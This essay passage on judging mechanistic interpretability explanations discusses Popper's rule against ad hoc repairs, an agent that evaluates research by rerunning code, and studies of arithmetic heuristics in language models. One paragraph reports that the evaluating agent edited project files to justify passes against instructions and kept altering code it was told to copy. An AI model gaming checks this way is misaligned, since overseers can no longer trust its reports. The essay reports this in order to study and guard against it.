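A written report can conceal changes to an experiment, whether a person or an agent wrote it. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) therefore built an agent that evaluates interpretability research by running its code. It checks whether the conclusions follow from the results, whether the results can be reproduced, and whether they hold for new models or data. They tried it on 30 projects. Agents replicated published work in ten and studied open questions in another ten, and human researchers carried out the rest.

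Over 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, often because of software errors. Other failures matter more for judging repairs. In 23% of the projects, the code did not match the plan, and an unannounced repair would produce the same mismatch. One agent replicating the indirect-object circuit concluded that its results strongly supported its hypothesis, although the circuit alone slightly favoured the wrong name on average, with −4.2% of the whole network's logit difference. In another project, ablating the proposed circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of ablating a random one.

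The evaluating agent found 67 of the 87 problems that human experts found, and 51 that they had missed. It agreed with the experts on more than 80% of the checks, compared with about 45% for versions that could not run the code. The experts were three of the paper's authors, and only one of them assessed each project, so the comparison gives little evidence of how much experts disagree with one another.

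Bai and colleagues ran each evaluation three times and counted a project as passing a check only if it passed all three times. This is the opposite of keeping the best of several attempts. If a bad project has a 5% chance of passing each run, and the runs are independent, it passes all three only 0.0125% of the time. But a sound project with a 95% chance of passing each run passes all three only 86% of the time.

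Rerunning the code can't reveal every kind of fitting. If a system tried 20 explanations on fixed prompts and published one that fit by chance, rerunning the code would reproduce that fit. An evaluator also needs a log of the earlier attempts and a set of prompts that the system never used.

The evaluator also needs supervision, because in early runs it sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, even though it had been told not to. Bai and colleagues restricted its file access and tracked any changes it made, but they report that it still occasionally altered code it was supposed to copy exactly. A safer setup gives the evaluator a read-only copy of the project and uses a separate program to run the original code.

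## Whether the rule is the right standard for circuits

Popper was thinking of theories such as Newton's, in which a few laws describe the motion of every planet. Critics could argue on several grounds that his rule is too strict for explanations of a trained network. There is also a case for applying it more strictly to networks than to planets, because researchers can copy a network and rerun it as often as they like.

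### Networks that are patchworks

Training rewards a network only for getting answers right, so the network may consist of many narrow rules. A true explanation of it would then be a long list of special cases, and would look like a failed theory that someone had kept patching.

The best-known evidence for this comes from *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, in which Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". Their circuit for Llama3-8B had a faithfulness of 0.96, and the score stayed high when they kept only about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the later MLPs. Many of these neurons follow rules of thumb, or *heuristics*. One responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when both numbers are the same. No single neuron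 calculates the answer, but together their small increases give the correct number the highest logit. The researchers could label 91% of the most important neurons by comparing their activations with a list of such patterns.

An explanation does not break Popper's rule just by containing thousands of heuristics, because each heuristic has implications for many prompts. For example, a heuristic for subtractions with results from 150 to 180 covers 25,916 of the 501,501 possible prompts in which both numbers and the result lie between 0 and 1,000. It implies that ablating the neurons that implement it should do more damage on those prompts than on others. An ad hoc exception, such as "something else happens on 407 − 12", implies nothing about any other prompt.

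Nikankin and colleagues tested this implication. For each heuristic, they set its neurons to zero and measured accuracy on 100 prompts that fit the heuristic and 100 that did not. Accuracy on the fitting prompts fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, and it generally fell less on the others. They had labeled the neurons from their activations, so the loss of accuracy was a separate result.

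The researchers explained the incomplete drop partly by saying that several heuristics contribute to each answer, so the rest make up for the missing one. Unlike an appeal to an unnamed backup head, this explanation can be tested. It implies that ablating neurons from several heuristics that fit a prompt should do much more damage than ablating the same number from heuristics that don't, and they found that it did. Another of their ideas failed its test, which shows that experiments can contradict the account even though it is a patchwork. If the model makes mistakes because too few heuristics apply to some prompts, wrong answers should have fewer applicable neurons than right ones. In a sample of 50 of each, the wrong answers had more.

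A true heuristic should also hold for other ways of asking the same question. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, compared plain calculations, word problems and Python code. They took problems that Llama-3-8B solved as code or in words but got wrong as plain calculations. They then copied the activations of neurons that mattered in all three formats from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected over 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction, while copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none.

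The neurons shared across formats are weaker evidence for the heuristics than they seem, because late neurons that carry the answer would pass it on however the model had worked it out. A more relevant test is whether each neuron keeps its labels, and on average only 30.6% of the shared neurons had exactly the same labels in all three formats. The labels overlapped more than chance would explain, but they were broad, such as "range of the result", so a neuron could keep its label while responding to a different range. The heuristics therefore carry over to new formats only in part.

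Sometimes apparent special cases share a mechanism. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February in later layers. It does this even though it represents the months as points on a circle, which might suggest that it moves six places around that circle and has separate mechanisms for weekdays and hours. The same 28 neurons in one MLP do most of that layer's computation for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. Ablating them lowered accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, whereas ablating all the other neurons in that MLP lowered it only to 86%.

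The shared mechanism rules out results that a circle of 12 would allow. On such a circle, totals of 9 and 21 are the same point, since both mean September. But when Feucht and colleagues patched activations from questions about months into ordinary sums, the model output different numbers for these two totals. When the model had answered a month question wrongly, the patched sum still came out right 63% of the time, which suggests that in those cases the model had added correctly and then failed to convert the total into a month.

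Individually, the 28 neurons look like heuristics. Two respond to whether the total is odd or even, and ablating only those two shifted probability towards neighbouring answers, such as January or March instead of February. Others respond to totals at intervals of 5, 10 or 20. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, point out that a neuron with an interval of 5 cannot distinguish 14 from 4, 9 or 19, but that neurons with different intervals together identify the total. Neurons that each follow a narrow rule can therefore carry out a general method together.

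The heuristics in the earlier study may not all belong to such a method, because that study covered thousands of neurons and four operations. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) describes two camps, one that finds algorithms in language models and one that finds heuristics. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) argues against a purely heuristic account, because it finds separate groups of neurons for separate digits. Queloz and Beckmann think that language models generally rely on coalitions of parallel mechanisms, some more reliable than others. In their example, Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by two routes. One estimates a total near 92 and the other works out that the last digit is 5, which together give 95. Even this account could be refuted, since blocking the second route should leave answers of about the right size with unreliable last digits.

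The claim that a network is a patchwork can be wrong. Bayat Makou and colleagues found different circuits for rare and common words, though each circuit also worked on the other group of words. When they repeated their search several times on words of similar frequency, the circuits still differed, so some of the variety came from the search and not from the model. Anyone who defends an exception by saying that networks are messy still has to show that this network is messy where the exception applies.

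### One network instead of a law of nature

Popper exempted some singular statements from his rule, such as the assumption that an unrepeatable measurement was an error. A critic could argue that a circuit explanation is also singular, because it describes one artefact, and that every repair to it should therefore be exempt too.

In *Falsifiability*, a singular statement is one that describes an occurrence, as "Tuesday's run gave 3.7 because of a memory fault" does. "A backup head takes over when the lookup head is missing" is not singular, because it covers every prompt within the scope and every future run. It also changes the explanation itself, unlike the statements that Popper exempted.

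A circuit explanation has to generalise even when a task has few enough prompts for researchers to run them all, because it makes claims about interventions as well as outputs. The critic might answer that a claim about the outputs of such a task merely summarises a finite list. But GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 2¹⁴⁴ (about 2 × 10⁴³) sets that someone could ablate on a single prompt, and nobody can check them all. The most famous repair that satisfies Popper's rule also concerned a single object, the planet Neptune.

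The exemption comes closest to fitting when an explanation covers a single output. Queloz and Beckmann discuss an experiment in which researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a description of a pregnant patient, and it suggested asking about visual disturbances. The researchers traced this suggestion to features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. When they inhibited those features, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits a rival diagnosis. Queloz and Beckmann say such an explanation justifies only local trust, for this type of diagnosis in this type of case. If researchers repaired it with an assumption about that one answer, they could perhaps claim the exemption, but a doctor could not apply the assumption to the next patient.

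### Patience with young ideas

Strict rules might eliminate good ideas before anyone can develop them. In his radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience* (1973), Lakatos pointed out that Newton's theory could not properly explain the Moon's motion when Newton published it, and that a distinguished physicist reported a refutation of relativity in the year it appeared. He wanted critics to treat new research programmes leniently, because they may take decades to make successful predictions. Paul Feyerabend went further in *Against Method* (1975), arguing that ad hoc hypotheses can be useful because they give a new theory time to develop and suggest what to investigate next. If any field deserves this patience, mechanistic interpretability does. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that people often call the field "pre-paradigmatic".

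The best reply is that tolerating a repair is different from counting it as support. The philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory, which means treating it as true, from pursuing it, which means working on it. In 2022 the hypothesis that the indirect-object circuit has backup heads was worth pursuing, but it was too early to accept it.

Lakatos thought scientists could honestly continue with a degenerating programme if they kept its record public, but he gave credit only for unexpected predictions. He meant this leniency for whole programmes. The programme of explaining networks by circuits can survive the loss of any particular circuit, so it doesn't need every repair to succeed.

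In Feyerabend's main example, Galileo's defence of Copernicus, patience with a theory turned out to be justified. Astronomers were also patient about the hypothesised planet Vulcan, which did not exist, and they could not tell from patience alone which kind of case they were in.

### Repairs that are useful without being true

Some researchers care more about what they can do with an explanation than about whether it is true. Neel Nanda argues for judging interpretability by results on real models, even when the understanding behind them is partial. Leo Gao defends the more ambitious aim of finding circuits that are necessary and sufficient for a behaviour, arguing that deeper understanding will carry over better when models change.

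Williams and colleagues are closer to the practical side, since they reject the assumption that a network has one correct division into parts. Biologists study cells, organs and ecosystems without treating one level as the real one, and researchers may likewise need different descriptions of a network to control its outputs, understand how it generalises and detect deception. Williams and colleagues would therefore judge a description by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, not by how well it mirrors the network's "real" structure. Their view also allows for several faithful circuits for one task. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that two circuits with little overlap can both preserve accuracy if their contributions to the output nearly match.

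Williams and colleagues do not discuss Popper's rule or ad hoc repairs, so we have to infer their verdict on repairs from their general standard. In most cases, that verdict would be the same as Popper's, because an engineer can't use a repair with no new consequences to predict the effect of an untried intervention. Popper also treated practical use as a kind of test. In *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (2025), he includes "practical technological applications" among the ways to find out whether a theory's new consequences hold.

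The two standards can conflict when an explanation is used to warn of failures. Suppose the invented network fails on long lists, and every long list engineers tried happened to mention a lamp. The engineers use the explanation of the network to decide which of its answers a person should check. Since every known failure came from a prompt that mentions a lamp, they withdraw the explanation for such prompts and have a person check all the answers to them. This repair is ad hoc and misses the cause, but it catches every failure as long as every long list mentions a lamp.

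How long the repair stays useful depends on the prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 is a long list without a lamp, the chance of at least one wrong answer reaches 50% within 693 prompts. If the network gets new users and the share rises to one in 50, it takes only 35 prompts. The engineers can't anticipate this, because their repair doesn't identify the cause and so gives them no reason to monitor the length of the lists.

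Real interpretations also stop working when inputs change. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* cites a refusal feature that researchers found in chat data but that failed to generalise to web text in the same model. The paper also describes a hypothetical translation model trained on data in which all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. A neuron that leads the model to choose the masculine form could be detecting doctors or men, and the training data can't show which. An engineer who altered the neuron to remove a bias about doctors might only damage the model's ability to express a gender that the text states. Testing the neuron on sentences about female doctors, or about men in other jobs, would show which it detects.

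For this reason the paper requires interpretations to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. It treats the first two as necessary but not sufficient for action, so interpretations must also predict what happens under new conditions. By the paper's own ratings, none of four common families of methods, including sparse autoencoders and probes, clearly meets all three standards.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* cites Popper on falsifiability but does not discuss his rule against ad hoc hypotheses. The paper's own standard suggests a stricter rule, that nobody should base an intervention on a repaired explanation until the repair has predicted something correctly under new conditions. Popper's rule requires only that the repair be testable in this way.

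The paper's own examples include a useful correction that need not generalise. A *concept bottleneck model* first predicts concepts that experts have chosen, such as signs of disease in an X-ray, and then bases its answer on them. In one study of knee X-rays, performance improved significantly when experts edited the model's predictions. Correcting the predictions for one X-ray can help that patient even if it implies nothing about the next. Engineers can likewise keep an ad hoc repair as a stopgap if they check regularly whether the inputs have changed, but they shouldn't present it as an explanation of why the network fails.

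### When a missing test is hard to excuse

Astronomers often have to wait to test their theories. In Lakatos's example, it took 72 years to find out whether Halley's comet would return as predicted. Nobody could remove Uranus to see how the other planets' orbits would change, or run the solar system again from the same starting point. Researchers who have a network's weights can do the equivalent in an afternoon. Wu and colleagues needed about two seconds to try every input to one of their small permutation networks.

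When a repair has no reported test, an assessor should consider whether its proponents could have run one. Suppose a repair is as likely to be right as wrong, and its proponents have privately run an easy, reliable test. They would report a pass 90% of the time but a failure only 40% of the time. If no result appears, the probability that the repair is right falls from 50% to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.30), or about 14%. If nobody could have run the test, the probability would stay at 50%. These figures are invented and assume that the proponents did run the test, but the direction of the change is the same whenever people report successes more readily than failures.

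There are still legitimate excuses for not running a test. Testing a claim about a whole class of networks may require training new ones, which few groups can afford for models the size of Llama-3.1-8B. Feucht and colleagues avoid this problem by not assuming that their mechanism exists in other models. Another excuse is limited access. An outsider can send prompts to Claude but can't inhibit its features, so only people with access to the weights could repeat the preeclampsia experiment. In that case, the developer should run the missing test or give an independent evaluator enough access to run it.

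An easy intervention can also give a result that is hard to interpret. Feucht and colleagues had to amplify the relevant features to ten times their normal strength to steer the model's answers about months, weekdays and hours. They suggest that these features alone may not fully override later computation. Their success shows that the features can change the answer, but is less informative about how much the features contribute at normal strength. A researcher can reasonably delay a verdict on a repair for this reason, but should then say which result would decide it.
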